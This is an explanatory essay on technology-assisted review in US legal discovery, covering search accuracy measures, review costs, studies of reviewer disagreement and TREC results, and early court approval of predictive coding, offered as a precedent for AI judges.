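# Technology-assisted review in legal discovery as a precedent for AI feedback on long tasks

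## What document review is and why it became too expensive

Document review is the stage of a lawsuit in which lawyers go through one side's files and decide which ones the other side has a right to see. In large American cases the files run into the millions, and for a long time lawyers read all of them, or at best only those left after a keyword search. In technology-assisted review (TAR), software does much of that reading, usually after learning from lawyers' decisions on a small part of the collection. American courts began to approve TAR in 2012, and since 2023 large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have begun to make the decisions themselves.

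AI systems now do tasks whose results take experts hours to check. AI judges, which score or compare the work of other AI systems, are replacing those experts. Litigators faced a similar problem earlier, when they could no longer afford to have lawyers read every document and had to persuade a hostile opponent and the court that a cheaper method was good enough. It is still unclear how much of what they learned applies to AI judges.

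### Discovery and the duty to search

Discovery is the pretrial part of a US civil case in which each side can demand evidence from the other. The Supreme Court explained in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), quoted in Brown (2013), that litigation works properly only when both sides know the relevant facts. Under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the requesting party lists the kinds of documents it wants, such as all messages about a drug's safety tests sent between two dates. The producing party, rather than its opponent, then searches its files and hands over the documents that fit the list.

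The work begins with collection, when staff or an outside vendor copy the mailboxes and drives of employees who probably have relevant material. Software then removes duplicates and converts the files into a form that lawyers can search and read on screen. *Technology-Assisted Document Review* (Belt, Kiker and Shetterly, 2012) describes a hypothetical case in which the email and files of just 20 employees come to 1 million documents after duplicates are removed.

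Review comes next, and it needs judgment. A first-pass reviewer, typically a junior or contract lawyer, opens each document and decides whether it is responsive, meaning that it falls within what the requesting party asked for, and whether it is privileged, meaning that the law protects it from disclosure. A client's confidential exchanges with a lawyer about legal advice, for example, are privileged. The producing party must hand over the responsive documents that are not privileged. More senior lawyers re-read a share of the first-pass decisions. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 guide to checking such work by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, gives 5% to 15% as a common range (three of its five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software). Hard questions go to an expert reviewer, a lawyer who knows the case well and whose decisions are the standard for judging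 everyone else's.

Rule 26(g) requires a lawyer to sign every discovery response. The signature certifies that the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry, that the response complies with the rules, and that it is not unreasonable given the needs of the case. A lawyer whose certification breaks the rule without substantial justification faces sanctions. The rule sets no minimum share of the responsive documents that a search must find. In a 2014 decision that Ahmadia and colleagues cite, a federal judge wrote that "no one could or should expect perfection from this process." They also observe that opponents rarely questioned a search as long as people read the documents, because lawyers on both sides knew the method from their daily work.

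How hard the producing party must look depends on proportionality, the rule that discovery must fit the needs of the case and, according to Grimm's *Are We Insane?*, that the parties' costs should not be unduly great given what is at stake. Rule 26(b)(1) lists six considerations: the importance of the issues, the money in dispute, each side's access to the information, each side's resources, how much the discovery would help to resolve the issues, and whether its burden or expense outweighs its likely benefit. Similar limits entered the rules in 1983. After a consultation that drew more than 2,000 comments, an amendment that took effect in December 2015 moved them into the definition of what a party may request in the first place, according to Duke Law Center for Judicial Studies' *Guidelines and Practices for Implementing the 2015 Discovery Amendments to Achieve Proportionality* (2015).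 Grimm, a federal judge, had seen thirty years of such amendments, while lawyers and clients kept complaining that judges did not enforce them.

### The searcher's conflict of interest

The producing party runs the search, pays for it, and may lose the case because of what it finds. Since a 1978 Supreme Court decision, courts have presumed that each side bears the cost of answering the requests it receives. Courts can depart from this presumption, as a federal court in Kansas did in *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems* (2020), one of the few cases where the figures are public. Ahmadia and colleagues report that the court awarded hundreds of thousands of dollars for 3,620.9 hours of review. But usually the requesting party can ask for a lot at little cost to itself, while the producing party has reason to search narrowly, because a narrow search costs less and turns up fewer embarrassing emails.

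None of this requires bad faith, because the boundary between responsive and unresponsive documents is vague. Belt and colleagues quote three lawyers, Maura Grossman, Conor Crowley and Joe Looby, who had ruled on responsiveness for a 2008 evaluation of search methods. They wrote that lawyers draw the line differently for different opponents, and even at different times in the same case, depending on the risk of handing a document over and the client's willingness to face a challenge for producing too little. The side under scrutiny therefore partly sets the standard used to judge its review.

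The requesting party sees only the documents it is given. In the Fannie Mae securities litigation, which Brown recounts, the federal agency that regulated the company claimed in 2007 to have produced everything that several former executives had subpoenaed. The executives then questioned an agency representative under oath and learned that the agency had not searched all of its off-site records. Without that questioning, they would have had little way to find out.

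### Measuring a search

Four ratios describe the results of a search, and all four can be calculated from one table. Suppose that software sorts 1,000 documents, 100 of which are truly responsive, and marks 120 as responsive. The other 880 form the discard pile, which the producing party sets aside as non-responsive without a person reading it.

| | Truly responsive | Truly non-responsive | Total |
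|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Discard pile | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Richness, also called prevalence, is the share of the collection that is responsive (100 ÷ 1,000 = 10%). It depends only on the files. Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the search found (80 ÷ 100 = 80%), and it is the measure closest to the duty to search. Precision is the share of the marked documents that are responsive (80 ÷ 120 = 67%). Poor precision mostly costs money, since lawyers may needlessly read 40 unresponsive documents and check them for privilege. Elusion is the share of the discard pile that is responsive (20 ÷ 880 = 2.3%).

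A search can have low elusion and still miss many responsive documents, because the discard pile is very large relative to the number of responsive documents. The search with 2.3% elusion missed a fifth of them. Ahmadia and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the collection has 1 million documents and a richness of 10%, and the software marks 100,000 as responsive and discards 900,000. If elusion is 5%, the discard pile holds 45,000 responsive documents, and recall is 55%.

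In a real case nobody can fill in the table without reading every document, so lawyers estimate it from a random sample, in which every document has the same chance of selection. If an expert reviewer draws 400 documents at random from a large collection and judges 40 responsive, the best estimate of richness is 10%. A second draw would give a somewhat different count, so the estimate comes with a confidence interval, here roughly 7% to 13%. The usual confidence level is 95%, meaning that if the reviewer repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

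Recall is harder to estimate precisely than richness because only the 40 responsive documents in the sample can be used. If the software had marked 32 of them as responsive, estimated recall would be 80%, with an interval from roughly 65% to 90%. According to Ahmadia and colleagues, estimating recall to within five percentage points takes about 385 responsive documents. Finding that many means judging more documents when responsive ones are rarer, about 3,850 at a richness of 10% and more than 19,000 at 2%.

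### What the reading cost

Clients once sent their lawyers a folder or a box of paper. By the time Belt and colleagues were writing, they more often sent a hard drive, and a single gigabyte can hold 70,000 to 80,000 pages, or 35 to 40 boxes. Email and cheap storage made huge productions far more common. They had been rare enough in 1972 that a judge in an IBM case marvelled at 17 million pages weighing 87 tons.

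The price of reading is the number of documents, divided by the number a lawyer gets through in an hour, times the hourly rate. ABA Journal's *Reducing Costs with Advanced Review Strategies*, a sponsored piece, takes 1.12 million documents, 55 documents an hour and $70 an hour:

1,120,000 ÷ 55 = 20,364 hours

20,364 × $70 = about $1.425 million

That is $1.27 a document, and ten weeks' work for 50 lawyers. The piece promoted software meant to reduce the cost of review, so its sponsor had no reason to understate that cost. Still, its assumptions are moderate compared with others in circulation. Brown cites a calculation by the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, in which a law-firm associate at $200 an hour reads 50 ten-page documents an hour. One gigabyte then takes 160 hours and costs $32,000, about two and a half times the cost per gigabyte in the sponsored example.

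An organization could run out of time for review before it ran out of money. The agency in the Fannie Mae case, which was not a party to the lawsuit, hired 50 contract lawyers to review about 660,000 documents. It spent more than $6 million on the executives' requests, over 9% of its annual budget, but still missed the deadline, and the court held it in contempt. Brown cites an estimate that 100 reviewers working ten hours a day, seven days a week, would need 54 years to review the emails in a dispute with a billion of them.

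*Where the Money Goes* (2012), by Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras of the RAND Institute for Civil Justice, is the fullest account of what companies spend on producing documents. Eight very large companies gave them cost data confidentially. Three made drugs, biotechnology products or medical devices; the others were in communications, electronics, energy, household products and insurance. Each company chose which of its cases to include, and Pace and Zakaras obtained at least some reliable figures for 57 lawsuits and regulatory investigations. Going by medians, review took 73% of the cost of producing documents, processing 19% and collection 8%. Outside law firms accounted for about 70% of the spending, vendors for 26% and the companies' own departments for 4%.

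Pace and Zakaras warn that these shares do not generalise, even to other large corporations, and their summary gives no dollar cost per case. Reveal, a vendor of review software, used a RAND figure of $18,000 per gigabyte to estimate an average of about $2.3 million per case, but it inferred that average from a handful of giant companies. Other estimates also vary widely. *Report on Preservation Costs* cites one survey's median of $20,000 for a defendant's discovery and another source's figure of $3.5 million for a "midsize" case, and GW Law notes that published costs per gigabyte or per document differ tenfold to hundredfold. It seems safe to say that reading everything had become unaffordable in the largest cases, but these figures do not show that the same was true of ordinary lawsuits.

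RAND calculated that the cost of review would have to fall by about three-quarters to match that of processing, the next largest expense. Pace and Zakaras admitted that this target was arbitrary, but they doubted that a smaller saving would quiet the complaints. They then examined ways to reach the target with people still doing the reading.

One way to cut the cost of review was to pay reviewers less. *Can A $100/Hr Law Firm Staff Reviewer Compete With A $25/Hr Contractor?* (2012), from the Association of Certified E-Discovery Specialists, gives two hourly rates in its title. A client who switched from the staff reviewer to the contractor would have cut the hourly rate by three-quarters. But a client can make that switch only once, and large companies were already making it. RAND judged that American contract rates had probably bottomed out. In a survey by ComplexDiscovery (2025), reviewers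 working on site still often cost more than $40 an hour. Lawyers in India or the Philippines charged less, but hiring them raised new worries about security, supervision and privilege.

There was a limit to how fast reviewers could read. The highest claimed speed was 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. A trained speed reader skims about 1,000 words a minute and takes in about half of them. At that pace, skimming 600 words, around a page and a half, uses up the full 36 seconds and leaves no time to open the document, think about it or click a button. Even 100 documents an hour would not have been enough, because going from 55 an hour to 100 saves only 45% of review time. Saving three-quarters would take 220 an hour, or about 16 seconds a document.

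Vendors advertised speeds of 200, 300 and even 500 documents an hour, using software that puts near-identical documents side by side, clusters documents by topic, or groups emails into conversations. RAND was sceptical because these tools organise documents without reducing their number, and a lawyer could reach such speeds only by routinely applying one decision to dozens or hundreds of documents at once. Some collections are repetitive enough for that, but Pace and Zakaras did not expect most large ones to be.

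The remaining way to cut costs was to have lawyers read fewer documents. Pace and Zakaras recommended predictive coding, the older name for the trained kind of TAR. Lawyers judge samples of the collection, and the software scores every other document by how likely they would be to judge it relevant. They judge further samples to refine the scores until the scores stabilise, then read only the documents that score high enough. There was little evidence on savings. One study suggested that the method would have saved about 80% of lawyers' hours on a collection they had already reviewed by hand, but it left out the vendor's fees. None of the eight companies was using predictive coding for review, and at the end of 2011 Pace and Zakaras could find no publicised case, with named parties and a named court, in which anyone had. Few lawyers wanted to be the first to defend the method before a judge,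 and the outside firms that would have had to recommend it stood to lose income they had long earned from review.

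## 1985 to 2011: testing how accurate the lawyers were

Lawyers who wanted to defend predictive coding before a judge had to compare it with something, most naturally a review in which people read every document. Many litigators believed such a review was nearly perfect. In 2007 the Sedona Conference called that belief a myth, but conceded that nobody had settled whether automated methods did better. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (2011), Grossman, a litigator, and Cormack, a computer scientist, linked the belief to three assumptions: that a discovery request defines its target more precisely than an ordinary search does, that lawyers judge relevance better than other people, and that having a lawyer examine every document is the safest method to defend in court. They noted that experiments could check the first two.

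### A search that found a fifth of the documents

The best-known early experiment, published by David Blair and M. E. Maron in 1985, tested keyword search rather than reading. It used about 40,000 documents from a lawsuit over a San Francisco Bay Area Rapid Transit train that had failed to stop at the end of the line. The documents were in a database that could be searched by any word in the text. The lawyers stipulated that they needed at least 75% of the documents relevant to each of 51 requests. For each request, skilled paralegals wrote Boolean queries (words joined by AND, OR and NOT) and revised them after looking at the results, until they believed they had reached 75%. On average, they had found 20%. About 80% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, so the results gave them no reason to suspect they had missed so many others.

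*Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes how Blair and Maron estimated the true recall. A random sample of the unretrieved documents would have contained very few relevant ones, so they wrote much broader queries, adding related terms, to find parts of the collection rich in relevant documents, and sampled from those. If a search retrieved 20 relevant documents and the samples suggested that it missed another 80, its estimated recall would be 20%. Blair and Maron didn't count relevant documents outside the sampled parts, so the true recall may have been even lower.

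The paralegals had trouble finding documents because people used different words for the same accident. According to *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010), the transit agency's side wrote of "the unfortunate incident", the victim's side of an "accident" or "disaster", and others of an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty". Blair and Maron thought that no searcher could predict all these terms. Gerard Salton, another information-retrieval researcher, disagreed, arguing that the paralegals could have found more by broadening their queries, or by having the system rank documents by relevance, if they had accepted more irrelevant results.

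Neither side of that argument had shown anything wrong with reading. Blair and Maron recommended more of it, since they wanted people to read each document and assign it index terms. Their experiment is better evidence of overconfidence. The searchers were experienced and had an explicit target, but they overestimated their recall almost fourfold. In a 2009 experiment by Maureen Dostert and Diane Kelly, most participants thought they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents, when average recall was 7%.

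### How often reviewers agree

The simplest way to test human review is to give two people the same documents and compare their decisions. The percentage of documents they agree on is a poor measure, because most documents in a typical collection are unresponsive. Two people who each marked 1% of the documents as responsive at random would agree on about 98% of them.

Researchers therefore often use overlap, also called the Jaccard index, which is the number of documents that both reviewers mark responsive divided by the number that at least one of them marks responsive. Suppose two reviewers mark 100 documents each, with 65 in common. Together they marked 135 different documents, so their overlap is 65 ÷ 135 = 48%. If we treat the first reviewer's decisions as correct, the second reviewer's recall and precision are both 65%.

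Real reviewers do about that well at best. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), Ellen Voorhees compared three sets of professionals' relevance judgments on 13,435 documents and 49 search topics. The two closest sets overlapped by 49%, and the other two pairs by about 42% to 43%. Voorhees concluded that 65% recall at 65% precision was a practical upper bound for a search system, because people agree with one another no better than that. The bound applies to the system's measured score, since even a flawless search would lose marks wherever the person whose judgments were used to score it had made a mistake.

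Voorhees had studied general search topics, but Roitblat and colleagues had the record of a real legal review. When Verizon acquired MCI, the US Justice Department demanded documents for its antitrust investigation. Verizon collected 2.3 million from 83 employees, and 225 lawyers reviewed the 1.6 million left after duplicates were removed. They worked 16 hours a day, seven days a week, for about four months. The review cost $13.6 million, or $8.50 a document, and Verizon handed over 176,440 items.

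About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers each re-reviewed the same random sample of 5,000 documents without seeing the original decisions. Two e-discovery companies also ran their classification systems over the collection. The table uses the original review as the standard for comparison. Its last column is calculated from the counts that Roitblat and colleagues published.

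| | Agreement with original review | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A (people) | 75.6% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 16.3% |
| Team B (people) | 72.0% | 53.9% | 18.3% | 15.8% |
| System C (software) | 83.2% | 45.8% | 27.1% | 20.5% |
| System D (software) | 83.6% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 23.3% |

The agreement rates in the first column are weak evidence of accuracy, since a system that marked every document non-responsive would have agreed with the original review about 90% of the time. But the software also did at least as well as the human teams on overlap and on the measures that Roitblat and colleagues used to correct for chance. They offered a partial explanation. A tired or distracted reviewer may decide the same document differently on different days, whereas a classifier generally does not. Two inconsistent reviewers will agree with each other less often than an inconsistent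 reviewer and a consistent classifier will, even if the classifier is no better at recognising responsive documents.

The standard for judging accuracy was a bigger problem. Teams A and B disagreed on 1,487 of the 5,000 documents, and Patrick Oot, a senior Verizon litigator and one of the study's three authors, ruled on each of these. When Grossman and Cormack measured the teams against the resulting decisions, Team A's recall rose from 49% to 77% and Team B's from 54% to 84%. Part of that rise is automatic, because every decision the teams agreed on counted as correct. By the same standard, the original review, whose production the Justice Department had accepted, had found only 216 of the 955 documents now classed as responsive, a recall of 23%.

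Changing the standard therefore changed the teams' measured recall by almost 30 percentage points, far more than any gap between people and software. Grossman and Cormack called the comparison inconclusive for this reason. Nobody could fairly repeat it with Oot's rulings as the standard, because one of the two companies had used them to set up its system.

Reviewers outside the Verizon case also disagreed. Thomas Barnett and Svetlana Godjevac, in a paper for ICAIL's *DESI IV Workshop on Setting Standards for Searching Electronically Stored Information* (2011), analysed a trial that a company had run to choose a review vendor. Five vendors and two law firms coded the same 28,209 documents, grouping each email with its attachments, after about three hours of training on the subject. The share of groups that a team marked responsive ranged from 23% to 54%. All seven teams agreed on 43% of the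 groups, most of which they marked not responsive. Of the 7,960 groups that at least one team marked responsive, all seven agreed on only 1,063. The company had planned to score the vendors against its outside lawyers, but it decided that neither law firm's coding was accurate enough to serve as a standard, and it never picked a winner.

Experts agree with their own earlier judgments more than with other reviewers, but not entirely. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) lists overlaps of 16% to 35% between different professional reviewers. A 2026 test by the law firm Redgrave found an overlap of 32% between an expert and first-pass reviewers. Cormack and Grossman compare the overlaps they list with those for a state archivist who judged the same email twice, from their 2017 paper, *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments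 on the Road to Total Recall*. The archivist's two sets of decisions overlapped by 81% on which messages fell under a legal hold, 64% on which were restricted, and 60% on which were public records. So even if one expert had time to read a whole collection, a second reading by the same expert would give a noticeably different answer.

### People and software on the same requests

By this point there was good evidence that reviewers disagreed with one another, but not that software did better. Testing that required giving both the same requests and documents and scoring them by the same standard. The data for this comparison came from the Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search technology that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sponsors. Jason Baron, director of litigation at the National Archives, had been involved in a massive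 search of White House email and had found little research on which methods suited lawyers. Baron (2007) describes that search as the origin of the track, which ran from 2006 to 2011.

*Evaluating Sentence-Level Relevance Feedback for High-Recall Information Retrieval*, a 2018 paper, calls the results of the track's main task from 2006 to 2008 "unexceptional". That task tested general search methods, and the best recall in 2008 was 55.5%, at a precision of 21%. That year the organisers added an interactive task that was closer to real practice. A senior lawyer, called the topic authority, spent up to ten hours explaining to each team what counted as responsive. Grossman, Crowley and Looby, who wrote that what lawyers treat as responsive varies with the opponent, were topic authorities in 2008. Teams could combine software and people however they liked. Volunteers then judged a sample of the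 documents, and any team that disputed a volunteer's decision could appeal to the topic authority, whose decision was final.

H5, a San Francisco search company, achieved 62.4% recall and 81.0% precision on 6.9 million documents from tobacco litigation, of which its staff had read 7,992. This result inspired Cormack to enter the 2009 task with a team from the University of Waterloo, using a method that began as an email spam filter.

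The 2009 collection held 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The organisers wrote seven mock requests for it. H5 worked on one request and Waterloo worked on four. H5's staff defined relevance in detail and wrote large numbers of narrow queries, each meant to find a few documents, nearly all of them relevant. They read samples of the results and corrected the queries until the measured accuracy was good enough.

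Waterloo's team began with ordinary searches and judged about 12,500 documents across the four requests, at about 22 seconds each. A program trained on those decisions then estimated how likely every other document was to be relevant. The team read the 50,000 or so documents with the highest scores, at roughly three seconds each, and searched again when it learned something new about a request. The four reviews took about 118 hours in total.

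Grossman and Cormack used the volunteers' decisions before any appeals as the human side of the comparison. Law students had judged the samples for two of the five requests, and lawyers at professional review companies had judged the other three. Grossman and Cormack used each sample of about 7,000 documents to estimate how the same reviewers would have done on the whole collection.

| Request | Assisted team | Documents the team read | Assisted recall / precision | Manual reviewers | Manual recall / precision |
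|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | Waterloo | 6,145 | 77.8% / 91.2% | Law students | 75.6% / 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | Waterloo | 12,646 | 67.3% / 88.4% | Law students | 79.9% / 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | Waterloo | 4,369 | 86.5% / 69.2% | Professionals | 25.2% / 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | H5 | 20,000 | 76.2% / 84.4% | Professionals | 36.9% / 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | Waterloo | 34,446 | 76.1% / 90.7% | Professionals | 79.0% / 89.0% |
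| Average | | 15,521 | 76.7% / 84.7% | | 59.3% / 31.7% |

The assisted teams read between 0.5% and 4.1% of the collection for each request, 1.9% on average. Their advantage in precision was far too large to be due to chance, but their average advantage in recall was not statistically significant, because it came from two requests on which the professional reviewers did very badly. On the other three requests, the professional reviewers and the assisted teams found about the same number of responsive documents, with differences within the margin of error.

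The manual review's precision was only 5% mostly because responsive documents were so rare. The published figures imply that only about 2,500 of the 836,165 documents concerned prepay transactions. Reviewers who wrongly marked just 4% of the rest as responsive would have added some 33,000 unresponsive documents to the production, enough to bring precision down to about 5%. A team that reads only the documents most likely to be responsive has far fewer chances to make this mistake than one that reads everything.

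### Objections to the comparison

The appeals are the most obvious weak point. A team appealed only when it disagreed with a volunteer, so every successful appeal changed the reference judgments in that team's favor and turned the volunteer's decision into an error. The volunteers could not appeal. The effect was large in 2008, when teams appealed 966 of 13,339 decisions and the topic authorities sided with them about 80% of the time. On one request, the rulings raised H5's recall by 47%.

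Grossman and Cormack replied that the process also protected the volunteers, because a volunteer's mistake counted as correct if no team noticed it. They found a few such mistakes. When a team and the volunteers made the same mistake, both looked more accurate than they were. This is a fair answer, but it depends on how diligently and honestly the topic authorities ruled. Grossman and Cormack also had an interest in the result, because they helped to coordinate the Legal Track and Cormack's team had done four of the five assisted reviews.

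They also checked whether the reviewers' misses were real. For the requests about destroying documents and about football, they looked at 211 documents that the professional reviewers had rejected but that the assisted team and the topic authority had both called responsive. They judged 65% of these to be inarguable errors. One was an email whose author would be "shredding 'till 11am", and another asked a colleague to pay $80 in fantasy football dues. In another 31%, the reviewer had misread the request as the topic authority defined it, for example by rejecting automated warnings that told employees to delete old email. The remaining 4% were debatable.

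These percentages probably overstate how much disagreement comes from carelessness. Grossman and Cormack did the classifying themselves and looked only at documents the topic authority had already ruled responsive. e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012) contrasts their view with that of William Webber, Praveen Chandar and Ben Carterette, who found that the chance of disagreement varied strongly with how high a search system ranked a document. This suggests that some documents are harder to classify. Better training or closer supervision can reduce careless errors, but may do little for documents on which two careful lawyers would disagree.

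Others asked whether the volunteers fairly represented a paid, supervised review team. Webber took up the question in *Re-examining the Effectiveness of Manual Review*, a paper inspired by Grossman and Cormack's article, according to a post quoted in Durusau's *How accurate can manual review be?* (2011). In Grossman and Cormack's own figures, manual recall ranged from 25% to 80%, depending heavily on the reviewers and the request. On the football request, the professionals matched Waterloo on every measure. Professional status did not help much elsewhere. Both of the worst recall figures came from review companies, while the law students found more than three-quarters of the responsive documents.

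Grossman and Cormack argued that, if anything, the conditions favoured the volunteers. The topic authority gave the volunteers detailed written guidelines, which in one case included the names of transactions and companies that the assisted teams had to research for themselves. The volunteers' samples also contained a higher share of responsive documents than the full collection, and people tend to miss more when there is less to find. But the assisted teams could question the topic authority directly, and a person had read every document that Waterloo's team submitted. In today's terms, Waterloo's work was a filtered review by a small team that came to know each request well. This combination of software and human review beat the volunteers, but the experiment cannot separate what the software contributed from what its users did.

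Eleven teams took part in 2009, and Grossman and Cormack picked H5 and Waterloo because they already knew these two had the best results. They adjusted their significance tests for having chosen two teams out of eleven, and the advantage in precision remained significant by a wide margin. That adjustment rules out luck, but it does not make the two teams typical. Later results at TREC were weaker. H5 and Waterloo had scored between 76% and 84% in 2009 on F1, a common measure that combines recall and precision and stays close to the lower of the two. A commercial provider of predictive coding led with 67% on one request in 2010, and another scored between 43% and 54% on three requests in 2011. The requests and the scoring standards changed from year to year, so these numbers do not show a decline, but a lawyer who bought predictive coding from a vendor in 2011 had no good reason to expect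 Waterloo's results.

The title of the 2011 article is consistent with this, because it says only that assisted review "can be" better. The organisers of the last Legal Track went a little further, writing that several teams had reached recall "about as high as might reasonably be measured" while people read only a fraction of the collection. CloudNine, an e-discovery vendor, quotes the passage.

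### Matching a fallible process

Roitblat and colleagues had already used this kind of evidence to make a legal argument. Rule 26(g) requires a reasonable inquiry, and the profession accepted review by large teams of lawyers as reasonable. A method that does as well as those teams should be reasonable too, other things being equal. Under this argument, a lawyer had to prove only that the software did no worse than the manual review it replaced, not that it found nearly everything.

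The studies support that lower standard fairly well. Separate research groups using different documents found that professional reviewers often disagreed about which documents were responsive, and no study found that reading everything was clearly more accurate than the best assisted methods. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, consider 65% recall and 65% precision a good result when measured against an independent expert's judgments, because a second expert who read the whole collection would do about as well. The majority vote of three experts might reach 75% on both. An opponent who insisted on 95% recall under those conditions would be demanding more than any lawyer could achieve.

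But recall figures are comparable only when the documents, the request and the standard used to measure recall are the same. A judge can't use Waterloo's 77.8% on prepay transactions or Team A's 48.8% at Verizon to determine whether 70% is acceptable in another case. The main comparisons also counted every responsive document equally, so a method could match the lawyers on average and still miss more of the documents that matter most to the outcome of a case.

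Software that matched the lawyers' decisions also copied how broadly or narrowly they read a request. Roitblat and colleagues did not see this as an obstacle, because software can reproduce either reading as long as the legal team applies it systematically. But requesting parties had reason to want a say in how the software was trained, since it would copy the other side's reading of their requests. The issue came up as soon as lawyers began asking judges to approve predictive coding in 2012.

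## 2012 to 2016: courts allow predictive coding

In October 2011 Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in the federal court in Manhattan, published a magazine article urging lawyers to use predictive coding in suitable cases. No reported decision had yet ruled on the method, so Peck told them to rely on the article "as a sign of judicial approval". Four months later he approved the method in a ruling, *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (Peck, 2012). Over the next four years other American judges and courts in Ireland, England and Australia also approved it.

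### Training the software, then freezing it

The first protocols that courts approved used simple learning, also called TAR 1.0. Lawyers train a classifier on a small part of the collection, then stop training it and apply it to the rest. The clearest account of the steps is a protocol that two mining companies agreed on in 2015, which Peck (2015) approved and published in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A.*

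The lawyers first draw a random control sample from the whole collection. An expert reviewer marks each document in it as responsive or not, which gives an estimate of richness. The lawyers keep these documents out of the training because they will use them to test the software, which could do well on its own training examples by memorising them.

The Rio Tinto protocol includes a formula for the size of the sample:

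n = X²NP(1 − P) ÷ [E²(N − 1) + X²P(1 − P)]

N is the number of documents in the collection, P the expected richness, E the margin of error, and X a constant that is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Lawyers who cannot guess the richness set P to 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of two percentage points, the sample is 2,395 documents for a collection of 1 million and 2,399 for a collection of 3 million. That margin applies to richness, and the margin for recall is much wider.

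Next the lawyers choose seed documents, the first examples for the software to learn from. They can pick these at random, but when richness is low they often use keyword searches to find more responsive ones. Reviewers mark the seed documents, and the software uses their decisions to build a model that scores every document in the collection. The reviewers then judge another batch, and the software rebuilds the model. After each round the lawyers compare the model's predictions for the control sample with the expert's decisions and calculate recall and precision. They also check how many documents have switched category since the previous round.

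When the results are good enough and have stopped changing much, the lawyers freeze the model and choose a cut-off score. In an example from Peck's article, the documents scoring above 50 made up 20% of the collection but included 97% of the responsive ones. A party might read everything above 50 and nothing below 15, and weigh the cost of reading the rest against what it would probably find there. A lower cut-off raises recall but gives people more to read.

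Finally, reviewers read the documents above the cut-off and produce the responsive ones that are not privileged. They read only a random sample of the discard pile below the cut-off, so this is a filtered review. If the sample contains too many responsive documents, they return to the training step.

### *Da Silva Moore*

Five women sued Publicis Groupe, one of the world's four largest advertising groups, and MSL, its American public relations subsidiary. They alleged that MSL discriminated against women in pay, promotion and dismissals. MSL had to search about three million emails from the accounts of some 30 employees. At the first conference, MSL's lawyer complained that the plaintiffs were reluctant to use predictive coding. Peck, the judge, was known to favor the method, and he joked that MSL must have been delighted when the case came to him.

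MSL's lawyers drew a random sample of 2,399 emails. According to OrcaTec's *Da Silva Moore Plaintiffs Slash and Burn their Way Through eDiscovery* (2012), they apparently found 36 responsive ones, a richness of 1.5%. Roitblat, whose Verizon study Peck cited, wrote the piece when he was designing software for OrcaTec, a competitor of MSL's vendor.

For the seed set, senior lawyers ran keyword searches and marked the top 50 results from each, then marked 4,000 more documents found with the plaintiffs' keywords. Up to seven training rounds would follow, and in each the lawyers would judge at least 500 documents the software suggested. They could stop early if a round changed the number of documents predicted to be responsive by less than 5% and found no new highly relevant documents. At the end they would judge a random sample of 2,399 documents from those predicted not to be responsive.

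If all seven rounds took place, these steps would require at least 12,298 human decisions (about 0.4% of the collection), not counting the results of MSL's own keyword searches. MSL also agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document it judged, including the non-responsive ones, and the plaintiffs could dispute any decision. But MSL planned to use its first random sample both to train the software and to measure recall, two uses that the lawyers in *Rio Tinto* later kept separate.

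The first big dispute was about how many emails MSL would review after the software ranked them. MSL proposed to review only the 40,000 highest-scoring emails, at about $5 each, or $200,000. Reviewing all three million at that rate would have cost $15 million. MSL had already spent or expected to spend about $350,000 on electronic discovery. Peck called the proposal a "pig in a poke", because nobody could know what a limit of 40,000 would leave out until the software had ranked the emails.

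The random sample suggests that Peck was right to refuse a fixed limit of 40,000 documents. It put richness at 1.5%, which meant the collection held about 45,000 responsive emails, with a margin of error from roughly 30,000 to 60,000. Even a perfect ranking might not have fitted them all into the top 40,000, and a real ranking would have missed many more. The final protocol had no fixed limit, but MSL could ask the court for relief if the software returned more than 40,000 documents.

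### The plaintiffs' objections and Peck's answers

After Peck approved MSL's method at a hearing in February 2012, the plaintiffs asked the district judge to overturn him. In *Plaintiffs' Rule 72(a) Objection to the Magistrate's February 8, 2012 Discovery Rulings* (2012), they complained mainly that the protocol had no agreed standard of relevance, no detailed method for calculating accuracy, and no passing mark. The plaintiffs asked whether it would be acceptable if the lawyers found 20 responsive documents in the final sample of 2,399.

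The first sample, drawn before any training, contained 36 responsive documents. Finding 20 in a sample of the same size from the discard pile would mean that more than half of the responsive emails were in that pile, and that recall was only about 45%. Yet by a significance test that Roitblat proposed, a count of 21 or fewer would have shown that the software was separating responsive documents from the rest, so a method could pass the test and still miss most of what the plaintiffs had asked for.

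The plaintiffs wanted a final sample of 16,555 documents. Roitblat replied that a sample of either size could measure elusion but neither could measure recall, because both would leave out all the documents the software had marked as responsive. He thought the plaintiffs already had what they needed, since they would see the documents and could object before the final review began.

The plaintiffs also objected that MSL had designed its method around cost. At the hearing, MSL's side had said of the 5% stopping rule, "There is no science to it." The plaintiffs' expert said that the vendor's patent suggested reading 10% to 35% of a collection, which in this case meant roughly 300,000 to 1 million emails. MSL's lawyer answered that MSL was not prepared to review a million documents in the first phase and had worked out a more modest process with its vendor. The plaintiffs argued that this mattered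 especially in a discrimination case, where the employer holds nearly all the evidence.

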